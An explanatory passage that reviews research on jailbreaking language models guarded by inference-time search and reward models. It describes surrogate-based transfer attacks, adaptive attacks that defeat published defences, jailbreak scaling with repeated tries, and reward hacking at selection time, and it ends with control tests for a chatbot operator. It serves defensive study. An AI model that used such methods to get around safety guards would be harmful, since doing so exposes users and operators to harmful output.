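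A safety test could copy this design by assembling pools of four harmful and four safe answers each, making some pools more uniform in wording than others, and counting how often $r$ picks a harmful answer. This would measure the effect of variety with $p$ held fixed.

Reducing the variety of candidates could either raise or lower accuracy. *Fixing the Broken Compass*, an ICLR 2026 paper on maths reasoning, found that too much variety impairs reward models. Best-of-N became less accurate as the sampling temperature rose, even though the pools contained a correct answer about as often as before until the temperature was quite high. In tree search, accuracy peaked at five children per node and fell with wider trees. The highest-scoring wrong answers were usually rare. According to the paper, reward models learn from a limited range of answer pairs and misjudge unfamiliar answers, which varied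 sampling produces more often.

If the same holds for safety, the effect of variety depends on what $M$ usually does. When $M$ mostly complies with an attack, more variety gives $r$ a chance to pick a rare refusal. The rare candidate is harmful if $M$ mostly refuses. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found that drawing more answers to a harmful request, or more varied ones, raised the chance that at least one was harmful. A good reward model would reject that answer, but a poor one might give it the top score.

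Experiments with several models are the best evidence that variety can protect. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, had language models answer harmful requests, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Debate among copies of one model often raised ASR above that of a single answer. In the Qwen2.5 family, this happened at every size tested except the largest, 14 billion parameters. When Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B debated in various combinations, ASR usually ended near that of the safest participant, and Qwen and Llama together had a lower ASR than either alone. Mixing models helped little in maths, because the strongest model could already solve most of the problems the others could.

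The safety sets were small, with 37 requests in one and 50 in each of the others, so a single request in the smallest set moves the ASR by almost 3 points. Adding a safer model also lowers the average $p$, the same confound as in the RefDiv experiments. But a lower average can't easily explain a pair that did better than its safer member. The models in that pair probably failed on different requests.

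Yang and colleagues also found that a single model became less safe when it revised its own answers. With Qwen2.5 3B, revision turned refusals into harmful answers almost twice as often as the reverse. They suggest that a model without safety instructions first explains its refusal, then becomes more helpful when asked to improve its response. The same effect could explain much of the gap Nahin and colleagues found between two kinds of search. On Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN's attack success rate was 0.368 under Best-of-8 and 0.831 under a tree search that repeatedly critiques and revises answers. AutoDAN doesn't target variety, so revision is a likelier cause of the gap than a loss of variety.

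Variety helps a guard when the candidates fail on different requests. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 20 percent of requests and never to the others. If they fail on the same requests, a perfect $r$ choosing between them still fails 20 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, it fails 4 percent of the time. The hardware company might therefore gain more from adding a second model than from drawing more answers from the first. The failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models used as judges, whose errors were so strongly correlated that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

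## Black-box adversaries, surrogates and transfer

RefDiv requires all the candidates for every trial prompt, but the hardware company's chatbot shows only one answer per message. An attacker who doesn't have the chatbot's language model must therefore run the search on another system and hope the resulting prompts also work on the chatbot.

Nahin and colleagues extend their threat model to a black-box adversary, which can send inputs to the target and read its outputs but can't see how the target produces them. The adversary sets up a surrogate, prepares prompts on it and sends them to the target. If a prompt works on the target too, the attack has transferred.

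In pure transfer, the attacker finishes all the prompts before sending any to the target, so success depends on how much the surrogate and the target have in common. Other black-box attackers adapt to the target by sending a prompt, reading the refusal, revising the prompt and trying again.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, prepared prompt injections without querying the target. They ran 20,000 messages through a surrogate, recorded its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and trained a small classifier on them to distinguish injections that worked from those that didn't. They then used the classifier to guide word-by-word edits to new prompts. The resulting injections had an average success rate of 49.6 percent across five models. Two of the five had served as surrogates, so the average probably overstates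 how well the method would work on an unfamiliar target.

### What training a surrogate could add

Nahin and colleagues built their surrogates from unmodified open language models, standard search procedures and public reward models, and reused the prompts from their white-box tests. They write that the attacker can "train a *surrogate TTS model*" (TTS stands for test-time scaling), but they didn't train one in their experiments. Their attack therefore takes less effort than one that trains a surrogate, and they didn't test that stronger attack.

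Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a surrogate model to imitate them. They mixed in about 5,000 of the surrogate's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests, and they never sent the target a harmful request during this stage. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. In all three, jailbreaks that worked well on the trained surrogate had more success on the target than jailbreaks that worked well on the surrogate before training.

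A company watching for suspicious messages might notice the volume of 52,000 harmless ones, but would find nothing odd in their content. At forty messages a day, collecting that many answers from the hardware chatbot would take about three and a half years. If the target has a guard, $r$ selects its answers, so the surrogate would also learn some of the reward model's preferences. But harmless instructions probably reveal little about how $r$ treats harmful answers.

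### Why attacks transfer

Researchers used surrogates against image classifiers before they used them against chatbots. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) traces the strategy to Szegedy and colleagues (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) and Papernot and colleagues (2016). An attacker can change a picture slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label, and a change computed for one classifier often misleads another.

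Gupta and colleagues explain this with two networks that compute the same function in different ways. One turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ internal numbers, $\phi(x)$, and combines them using weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Suppose two networks compute the same output in different ways. One multiplies its internal numbers $\phi(x)$ by the weights $w$ and sums the results. The other does the same with the internal numbers $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix that cancels out of the output. If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. When $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack of its size on the first network, the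 effect on the second is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ as large, where $H$ is the dimension of $\delta$. For $H = 4{,}096$ that is 1.2 percent, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one.

Their experiments with language models fit this account. They optimised soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed into a model in place of words, and these almost never worked on other models. When they optimised ordinary text on two models and tried it on 14 others, success rates for a single attack ranged from 0 to 100 percent. RefDiv changes only text, so its prompts can transfer, but the proof doesn't establish how often they will. It assumes that both networks compute exactly the same function, which Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 don't.

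Transfer should therefore be more common between models that are more alike. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open models, using 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests. To measure how similar two models were, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations, then counted how often the neighbours matched. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on a very similar model, but only sometimes on a less similar one. Training a surrogate to imitate another model raised both similarity and transfer, so the link is more than a correlation, although such training may also change other things that matter.

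*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that adversarial suffixes optimised on Qwen3 4B worked 25 to 36 percent of the time on the larger Qwen3 32B, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belong to other model families. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models might be similar in how they represent refusal, which corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's activations. The suffixes that pushed a model furthest from that direction were the most likely to transfer.

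### When the attacker doesn't know the search

Not having access to a system can mean several things:

| What the attacker doesn't know | Test by Nahin and colleagues |
|---|---|
| $T$ | prompts made for Best-of-N tried on tree search, and the reverse, with the same $M$ |
| $M$, although the attacker knows that the target searches | none |
| $M$, $T$, $r$ and whether the target searches at all | prompts made on open models tried on closed ones |

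Nahin and colleagues call the test with unknown $T$ black-box, although the attacker knows $M$ and prepares the prompts on it. On Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 27B, prompts made for either Best-of-N or tree search worked about as well on the other. On Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, prompts transferred notably better from Best-of-N to tree search than the reverse.

This is unsurprising for Llama, because RefDiv's direct attacks also succeeded about twice as often on tree search as on Best-of-N. The same explanation doesn't work for Qwen3, because direct attacks on either search almost always succeeded. Revision may be the reason, since only the tree search revises answers, and revising can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Nahin and colleagues didn't test this.

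They take transfer between searches as a sign that the weakness comes from inference-time scaling in general and not from particular models. But $M$ is the only part that stays the same in this test, and a prompt that makes $M$ comply nearly every time will work with any search or none. The tree search also seems to have returned the same answers regardless of its ratings, so the test may show only that prompts made for a guarded system work on one without a working guard, and sometimes the reverse.

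Nahin and colleagues could have run the test missing from the table with little extra work. They already had four open models set up with Best-of-N, so they could have sent the prompts made on each one to the other three. The target would then have combined an unfamiliar language model with a known, working guard.

### Transfer to closed models

The closed targets were GPT-4.1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic. Prompts made on Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average ASR, whichever search method produced them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable target and o3-mini the least. The highest ASR on o3-mini was 0.34, for prompts made on Llama with Best-of-N.

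All five models came out between late 2024 and mid-2025. Nahin and colleagues posted their paper in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026, and all three companies have released newer generations since. There don't seem to be any published tests of RefDiv on the newer models.

The figure of 0.34 is easy to misread as a third of all harmful requests, but Nahin and colleagues sent the closed models only prompts that had already succeeded on the source. Let $S$ be the event that a prompt succeeds on the source. The overall success rate on the target is then

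$$\Pr(\text{target}) = \Pr(S)\Pr(\text{target} \mid S) + \Pr(\text{not } S)\Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{not } S)$$

and 0.34 is only $\Pr(\text{target} \mid S)$. On Llama with Best-of-8 and PairRM, $\Pr(S)$ was 0.465, so the prompts that Nahin and colleagues sent on would have succeeded for about 16 of every 100 original requests. The full rate could be somewhat higher, because some prompts that failed on Llama might have worked on o3-mini.

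The count of 16 also assumes one prompt per request. In a test of whether a filter for odd-looking text would stop the attack, Nahin and colleagues count 444 successes among 1,040 RefDiv prompts for the same model, search and reward model. AdvBench has 520 requests, so each presumably had two prompts. If they sent all 444 to o3-mini and 34 percent worked, the roughly 151 successes would cover between 15 and 29 percent of the requests, depending on how often both prompts for a request succeeded.

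An attacker can test prompts on the surrogate and send only those that work, so the conditional rate measures how often a prompt sent to the target succeeds. An attacker with a particular request in mind needs the overall rate, because they may never find a prompt for it that works on the surrogate.

A conditional rate can also rise without the attack improving. If Nahin and colleagues had used the OpenAssistant reward model instead of PairRM in their surrogate, only 27 percent of Llama's prompts would have counted as successes. The attacker would have sent fewer prompts to o3-mini, but these would probably have been the stronger prompts or the easier requests, so their success rate would probably have been higher than 0.34.

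### Did the closed targets have a guard?

Nahin and colleagues report reaching the closed models through the companies' own interfaces, and they don't describe drawing several answers or ranking them. The companies may do this internally, and some of the models reason at length before answering, but nothing in the experiment shows that a reward model chose among candidates. The results are therefore evidence of transfer from one language model to another, but not that prompts can get past an unknown reward model or that the weakness of inference-time scaling extends to closed systems.

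The ASR of an unguarded model says very little about what would happen with a guard. Suppose each prompt went to o3-mini once, and 34 percent of the answers were harmful. Now suppose that someone adds Best-of-8:

| How the harmful answers are spread | Reward model | ASR with Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt gives a harmful answer 34% of the time | ranks perfectly | 0.02% |
| 34% of prompts always give one, the rest never do | ranks perfectly | 34% |
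| Every prompt gives a harmful answer 34% of the time | ranks harmful answers first | 96% |

Nahin and colleagues could have narrowed this range by drawing eight answers from each closed model and using PairRM to choose among them. This would have required eight times as many calls, but the experiment would have matched the threat model.

The judge is another reason for doubt, because a newer model may refuse in words that aren't on the judge's list of refusal phrases. Angell and colleagues also found that judges considerably overstate transfer when they count harmless non-refusals as successes.

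Nahin and colleagues also sent their prompts to four safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3 and 4, and two moderation services from OpenAI. On average, about 82 percent of the prompts made on Llama with Best-of-N got past them. This matters to a company that screens messages with such a classifier, but it isn't evidence about $r$, which in their threat model scores only the answer. They don't report how many of the original requests the classifiers would have caught, so the figure doesn't show how much RefDiv helped.

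### Are harder sources better?

Nahin and colleagues attribute Llama's success as a source model to its resistance to attack. They argue that weak prompts work on Qwen3 and Mistral, so the search can stop there, whereas Llama and Gemma require more sophisticated ones. They also compare prompts for two requests where Llama's prompt worked on o3-mini and the other models' prompts failed, and attribute the difference to the more formal and abstract wording of Llama's prompts. Two examples chosen because Llama's prompt worked and the others failed can't show whether wording was the reason.

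The general idea is plausible. RefDiv doesn't stop early on an easy model, because it never checks whether a prompt has succeeded. But if $M$ complies with nearly every trial prompt, the compliance signal can't separate strong prompts from weak ones, as it could on a more resistant model. Success on a resistant source is also better evidence that a prompt will transfer. Angell and colleagues found that stronger jailbreaks transfer better, and a prompt needn't be strong to work on a model that complies with almost everything.

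However, sending the target only the prompts that succeed on the source could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the requests are easy, and any prompt for them works on the target 40 percent of the time, while prompts for the other half work 10 percent of the time. A resistant source that yields successful prompts only for the easy half will have a transfer rate of 40 percent, while a source that yields them for every request will have a rate of 25 percent. The resistant source looks better, although its prompts are no stronger and it produces fewer successes on the target per 100 requests (20 instead of 25).

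Tree search helps to separate these explanations. With tree search, RefDiv's ASR was at least 0.967 on all four sources, so nearly the same requests were transferred to the closed models from each. Llama was still the best source on average, and the choice of requests can't explain much of that. Resistance is also a less convincing explanation, because Llama was hardly more resistant than the others under tree search. Llama may be more like the closed models in some way that affects transfer. Nobody outside the companies can measure this similarity as Angell and colleagues did, because the closed models' activations aren't public.

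Other studies give the idea some support:

- *Snare* (2026) compared suffixes made on three open models and found that those from Llama 3 8B transferred best. This could be due to something particular to Llama models rather than to their resistance.
- *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, found that attacks pass more easily from advanced models to weaker ones than the other way.
- *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that prompts made for OpenAI's o4-mini transferred better to Qwen2.5-Max than the reverse, where success fell to 40 percent on one set of questions.

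Swapping two models changes both the source and the target, so a difference between the two directions of transfer may only mean that one model is easier to attack. A better test would keep the target and the requests fixed, use several source models from each family that vary in how well they resist attack, and try every prompt on the target, including those that failed on the source.

### Why failed transfer doesn't show robustness

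When a pure transfer attack fails, the target may be robust or the surrogate may be a poor stand-in for it, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A successful transfer does reveal a weakness in the target, provided the judge classified the output correctly.

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, show how far the result depends on the method. Their attack used a language model to write and revise prompts, and the output probabilities of a surrogate to decide which prompts were promising. They tried it on 50 harmful requests and sent the target either the single best prompt for a request or every prompt from the search, up to 240. The table also gives the better of two older attacks, PAIR and TAP-T, which revise their prompts after reading the target's replies:

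| Target | Best prompt only | All prompts, one surrogate | All prompts, three surrogates combined | Attacks that use replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28–42% | 78–94% | 86% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2–4% | 10–18% | 36% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 10–14% | 6–30% | 56% | 20% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0–2% | 2% | 0% |

The ranges cover three surrogates. A tester who sent only the best prompt would have concluded that o1-preview resists about nine attacks in ten. Sending every prompt from a search that averaged the three surrogates' scores broke it on more than half of the requests. The attacker used the target's replies only to see which prompts had worked, not to improve them. PAIR and TAP-T do use replies to improve their prompts, but they did worse on o1-preview than the combined surrogates, so using replies isn't always an advantage. Cygnet's strict safety filter blocked almost everything.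 Its low figures are more persuasive than a low figure from a single attack because several different methods failed.

Attack success on newer models also depends on the attack used. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that all the earlier attacks it compared scored zero on GPT-5, while its own method reached 18.7 percent there and 46.7 percent on GPT-4.1. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts made on Qwen2.5 14B succeeded 20.8 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the suffixes from Qwen3 4B almost never worked. The two studies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set different tasks, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better, and neither figure measures the model's robustness in general.

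Attacks that alter a picture so that a model mistakes it for another have followed a similar course. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) found that one such attack succeeded 39.5 percent of the time on GPT-4o but only 5.5 percent on GPT-5.4. A few months later, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported that a new attack succeeded an average of 66.7 percent of the time on five later models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

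High transfer rates should be interpreted with the same care. *ICON* (2026) reports that prompts developed on Claude 4.5 succeeded 95.9 percent of the time on GPT-4o, but this rate counts only prompts that had already worked on Claude. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) selected more strictly, transferring only the 40 attacks that had received the top harm score on an open model, gpt-oss 120B. Even these had an average success rate of no more than 16.2 percent on two Claude models.

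Attacks that query the target can also give false reassurance. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested image classifiers that read ballots. Some looked robust against direct query attacks, but none fully withstood adversarial examples prepared on other classifiers. The hardware company would therefore learn more by running both kinds of attack on its chatbot than by running either one for longer.

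## Search budgets, attack budgets and attacks designed for the defence

An attacker who keeps trying has a better chance of success, and a defender who draws more candidates should be able to reduce that chance. An attack success rate (ASR) depends on how much computation each side used and on whether the attacker designed the attack for that defence. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the same attack on the same language model succeeded on 34 to 90 percent of requests, depending on how widely the system searched.

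### What the defender's computation buys

Qiu and colleagues found that tree search, which has done well on reasoning problems, uses computation inefficiently for safety. They guarded Llama 3 8B with Llama Guard 3 1B as the reward model. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, Best-of-N reduced the ASR to about 0.5, compared with about 0.7 for beam search and about 0.8 for Monte Carlo tree search.

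They blame the computation that the extra reward calls require. When they gave beam search four children per node instead of two, the ASR fell from 0.78 to 0.56, but the computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. These ASRs are multiples of 1/32, so the comparison probably used only 32 requests, which is too few for small differences to mean much.

Their own system, SAFFRON-1, uses a reward model that scores every possible next token in one call. Training such a model looks expensive, because each position in a text would need a score for thousands of tokens. They avoid this by training only on the token that actually came next. For a text $s$ followed by the token $a$, the new model's prediction $\hat{r}(s)_a$ should match Llama Guard's score $r(sa)$, so training minimises

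$$\big(\hat{r}(s)_a - r(sa)\big)^2$$

A token that never occurs in the training texts gets no useful training, so its predicted score could be anything. SAFFRON-1 gives such tokens a score of minus infinity so that the search never picks them. It also limits the search to the most likely tokens that together make up 80 percent of $M$'s probability. When several answers begin with the same words, it reuses stored computation.

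The main test used Harmful HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack forced the first ten tokens of the answer and let the system write up to 32 more. All the defences had the same average computation as Best-of-32:

| Defence | ASR, Harmful HEx-PHI | ASR, Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.897 | 0.660 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.794 | 0.435 |
| Beam search | 0.758 | 0.415 |
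| Best-of-N | 0.582 | 0.285 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.409 | 0.175 |

SAFFRON-1 clearly did best. Best-of-32 failed 58 percent of the time, but it would have failed only 3 percent of the time if answers were independently harmful with probability 0.897 and the reward model ranked them perfectly. Either some requests almost always produced harmful answers, or the reward model often ranked a harmful answer above a safe one.

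More search kept lowering the ASR, but slowly. SAFFRON-1's ASR on Harmful HEx-PHI was 0.827 when it kept one partial answer at a time and 0.336 when it kept 64. On average, each doubling of the number kept cut the ASR by about 14 percent. This trend may not continue, but if it did, reaching an ASR of 1 percent would require keeping several hundred million partial answers at a time.

The levels themselves may be too low. Tan and colleagues write that they follow SAFFRON-1 in using Llama Guard 3 1B as the judge. If that model did judge the outputs, the search was raising an approximation of the judge's own score, and some of the improvement could come from answers the judge wrongly accepts. With a limit of 32 new tokens, the test would also miss an answer that starts with a disclaimer and turns harmful later.

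The attack was the same for every defence and took no account of the search, the reward model or the 80 percent cut-off. An attack designed for SAFFRON-1 might well start with the cut-off, because the reward model can't select a refusal that the cut-off has excluded.

### Tests of IMMUNE and SEAT

The other two guards that score text while $M$ is writing it also faced attacks that nobody had designed for them:

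| | IMMUNE | SEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five that accept pictures as well as text | mainly Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B |
| Attacks | a published collection of jailbreak prompts, harmful requests presented as pictures, pictures with optimised noise | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, and DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fiction |
| Designed for this defence? | no | no, with settings from an earlier defence's tests |
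| What counts as success | any of three answers is harmful | the returned answer is harmful |
| A strong result | LLaVA-1.6, text prompts: ASR falls from 60.3% to 2.5% | Vicuna 7B: 0 to 6% across the four attacks |
| A weak result | MiniGPT-4 13B, prompts built on logic: 57 to 59% | Guanaco 7B, GCG: 22% |

Ghosal and colleagues list as a limitation that they used only static datasets and no attacks aware of the defence. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may learn to exploit SEAT's fixed thresholds and decoding rules. Their main attack success rates for SEAT are all multiples of 2 percent, which suggests 50 prompts per attack. Zero successes in 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

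SEAT's low attack success rates (ASRs) come mostly from its ability to refuse. Tan and colleagues tested several methods against GCG on Vicuna 7B, using the same reward model for each. With four branches, the ASR was 90 percent for Best-of-N, 80 percent for SAFFRON-1 and 2 percent for SEAT. But SEAT's ASR was 0 percent with a single branch, so its success can't come from choosing among branches. When they removed SEAT's refusal rule and its smoothing of risk over time, its ASR on the four attacks was between 64 and 82 percent.

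SEAT refuses when every branch's safety score is below 0.75, which makes those scores an obvious target for an attacker. With a threshold of 0.65, GCG's ASR was 46 percent. An attack that raised every branch's score by 0.1 would have the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.1, so a fairly small error in the scores could undo much of the protection.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack reuses prompts that worked on another system, or runs a general-purpose search that isn't tailored to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the defence under test. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop that proposes prompts, scores them against the defended system, selects the best, and updates how new prompts are proposed. The updates can come from gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search or a person.

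The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 published defences tested, although most of the defences had originally reported ASRs near zero. For two defences that reword or mark up the prompt, ASRs rose from as low as 1 percent under a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95 percent under adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the ASR rose from 2 to 96 percent.

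In one experiment, a persistent search usually succeeded against the MELON defence without any knowledge of how it works, though that knowledge helped. MELON guards against prompt injection by running the model a second time on a dummy task and checking whether it takes the same actions. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it.

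None of the 12 defences is reward-guided decoding, but four are detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe, much as a reward model scores it. The attack received each detector's confidence score and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent of the time against the fourth. These results are a good reason to expect SAFFRON-1, IMMUNE and SEAT to do considerably worse against an adaptive attack than in their own tests, although we can't use them to predict an ASR for any of the three.

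Ghosal and colleagues have a theoretical reason for more optimism, which is that their guard acts after the attacker has chosen a prompt. Let $R(x, \pi)$ be the true safety of the answers when the attacker sends $x$ and the system answers according to $\pi$. Responding to the other side's choice is never a disadvantage:

$$\max_\pi \min_x R(x, \pi) \le \min_x \max_\pi R(x, \pi)$$

The right-hand side is what a guard achieves if it finds the best possible response to every prompt. A real guard is a fixed program $g$ that turns each prompt into a way of answering, so an attacker who knows the program can aim for

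$$\min_x R(x, g(x)) \le \min_x \max_\pi R(x, \pi)$$

An adaptive attack exploits the gap between these two quantities by looking for prompts to which the guard responds badly. IMMUNE considers ten possible tokens at each step and ranks them with an imperfect reward model, so such prompts probably exist, but tests on fixed datasets can find them only by luck.

OpenAI's January 2025 study of o1-preview and o1-mini raised similar hopes for longer reasoning, but its results are now out of date because later attackers did much better by reading the model's reasoning or combining surrogate models. More computation can still help a defender, but a drop in attack success with more computation under one set of attacks doesn't show that the same will happen under the next.

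Attack budgets also complicate comparisons between kinds of attacker. On a selected subset of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and people succeeded 100 percent of the time. The human figure is the collective result of participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants. It shows that every one of those defences could be broken, but one person working for an afternoon might not beat the automated search.

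### A hundred tries

A perfect Best-of-8 with $p = 0.5$ fails 0.4 percent of the time, so an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 33 percent chance of at least one success if the tries are independent. If the defence instead always fails on four of 1,000 requests and never on the rest, its average failure rate is still 0.4 percent, but repeating a request 100 times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once.

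Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work out what happens between these extremes. Let $P$ be the probability that a single answer to a given request is safe. The attacker fails $k$ times in a row with probability $P^k$, so the ASR with $k$ tries, averaged over requests, satisfies

$$1 - \text{ASR}_k = \mathbb{E}[P^k]$$

When $k$ is large, only the requests with the highest $P$ still contribute. Under a mild assumption about how many such requests there are,

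$$1 - \text{ASR}_k \approx C\, k^{-\nu} e^{-\mu k}$$

where $C$ and $\nu$ depend on how the requests are spread near the top of the range, and $e^{-\mu}$ is the highest value that $P$ can approach.

If $P$ gets arbitrarily close to 1 for some requests, $\mu$ is zero and the attacker's failure rate falls only as a power of $k$. For example, if $P$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the failure rate is $1/(k+1)$, so reaching 1 percent takes 99 tries and reaching 0.1 percent takes 999. If $P$ never exceeds 0.9, the failure rate falls exponentially, and 44 tries are enough to bring it below 1 percent.

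Halder and colleagues found both patterns when they sampled repeatedly from open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using requests from AdvBench and another standard set. Without an attack prompt, ASR rose slowly, as a power law. With prompts from GCG or AutoDAN, it rose exponentially on several models, including Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. One stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law even under attack. Halder and colleagues explain the two patterns with a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which a longer attack prompt acts like a stronger magnetic field. The measurements can't resolve failure rates below about one in a thousand, so the shape of the curves below that rate is a guess.

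They tested no defences, but the formula also applies to a guarded system if $P$ is the probability that the returned answer is safe. Exponential growth can still be slow in that case. Suppose an attack makes each candidate harmful with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A Best-of-8 defence that always picks a safe candidate when there is one then fails once in a hundred million tries, and the attacker needs about 70 million tries for an even chance of success. If the probability is 0.9 instead, two tries give the attacker a chance of about 68 percent.

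Under the same ideal assumptions, the defender can offset a hundredfold increase in the attacker's tries with only 7 extra candidates at $p = 0.5$ and 44 at $p = 0.9$. The measured curve for SAFFRON-1 is far less favourable, as a 64-fold increase in width left the ASR above a third of its original value.

An ASR that already allows several tries needs different treatment. Ghosal and colleagues count a prompt as successful if any of three answers is harmful. Their 2.5 percent therefore corresponds to a per-answer rate of about 0.8 percent if the answers are independent, or 2.5 percent if the same prompts produce harmful answers every time. The same system would usually have a lower ASR if it were measured with one try per prompt.

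### Search that fails without an attacker

Drawing more candidates can make a system less safe even without an adversary. Wachi and colleagues prove this for a system in which a safety filter discards some candidates and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one that remains. The reward model may measure quality rather than safety. They use the term "safety hacking" for cases where the returned answer is harmful despite passing the filter.

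For a given prompt, let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single draw from $M$ is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above $t$. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same for a harmful answer. Then for any $t$,

$$\Pr(\text{harmful output}) \ge \big(1 - \Psi_A(t)\big)^N - \big(1 - \Psi_A(t) - \Psi_B(t)\big)^N$$

The right-hand side is the probability that no safe answer scores above $t$ while at least one harmful answer does. Whenever that happens, the system returns a harmful answer.

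In the paper's example, $t$ is so high that no safe answer scores above it, but 1 percent of draws are harmful answers that pass the filter and score above it. The bound becomes $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 1 percent for a single candidate, 8 percent for 8, 63 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 500. A filter and a reward model could have excellent average results and still behave like this, because a problem that affects one answer in a hundred barely changes an average.

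The example depends on its extreme assumption about $t$. Suppose instead that 1 percent of draws are safe answers that pass the filter and score above every harmful one. The chance of a harmful output is then at most $0.99^N$, which is below 1 percent for 500 candidates. The result depends on whether safe or harmful answers get the highest scores, which a reward model's overall accuracy doesn't determine.

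The proof also requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it covers Best-of-N but not beam search or Monte Carlo tree search. Wachi and colleagues suspect, but don't show, that searches which steer towards high scores could make the problem worse. If the filter passes everything, the system is ordinary Best-of-N, so the same bound applies to the hardware company's chatbot.

Harmful answers don't need a high average reward to be selected. In one simulation, 39 percent of draws are safe answers with a mean reward of 0.8, 1 percent are harmful answers that pass the filter and have a mean reward of 0.2, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The rewards of the harmful answers vary five times as much as those of the safe ones. The share of returned answers that are harmful rises from 2.3 percent with one candidate to 99.96 percent with 8,192. Choosing at random among the answers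 that pass keeps the share near 2.3 percent.

With real models and practical values of $N$, the effect was far weaker than the certainty that the theory predicts in the limit, and its direction depended on the reward model. When Wachi and colleagues drew 256 candidates from Qwen2.5 7B instead of one, the rate of harmful outputs rose by about 4 percentage points with the Beaver reward model and fell by about 2 with Skywork. A different safety filter led to a similar but smaller rise. The requests were harmful, but nobody had optimised the prompts against the reward model.

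This is closely related to reward hacking, in which a system optimises an imperfect score so hard that the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. People usually discuss this as a training problem, but Wachi and colleagues cite work, including *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), showing that heavy selection at answering time can also cause it. They saw the same symptom in their own experiment, where the reward of the chosen answers rose as $N$ grew under Beaver, while a separate judge's rating of their safety and usefulness fell.

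Their remedy is to stop always taking the top answer. The system instead draws at random from the candidates that pass the filter, favouring high rewards only up to a limit. Let $\kappa$ be the share of harmful answers among those that pass, and let $C$ measure how far the system's choices depart from a purely random pick, for which $C = 1$. Then, for any number of candidates,

$$\Pr(\text{harmful output}) \le \kappa + \sqrt{(C - 1)\,\kappa\,(1 - \kappa)}$$

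With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $C = 2$, the limit is about 11 percent, which is much better than near-certain failure but still 11 times the rate of a random pick. The remedy also can't remove harmful answers that the filter has let through, and it loses some of the benefit of a good reward model. With Skywork and 256 candidates, it returned harmful answers 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for taking the top answer.

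### Control runs for an attack result

To find out why an attack on its chatbot succeeds, the hardware company could take one list of forbidden requests and one judge and run the following tests:

1. **The plain requests on $M$ alone.** This gives the rate of harmful answers with no attack and no guard.
2. **The attack's prompts on $M$ alone.** The increase over the plain requests is the attack's effect on the language model.
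3. **The same prompts on the guarded system, with several values of $N$.** The prompts have to stay fixed, which they didn't in RefDiv's runs with different $N$.
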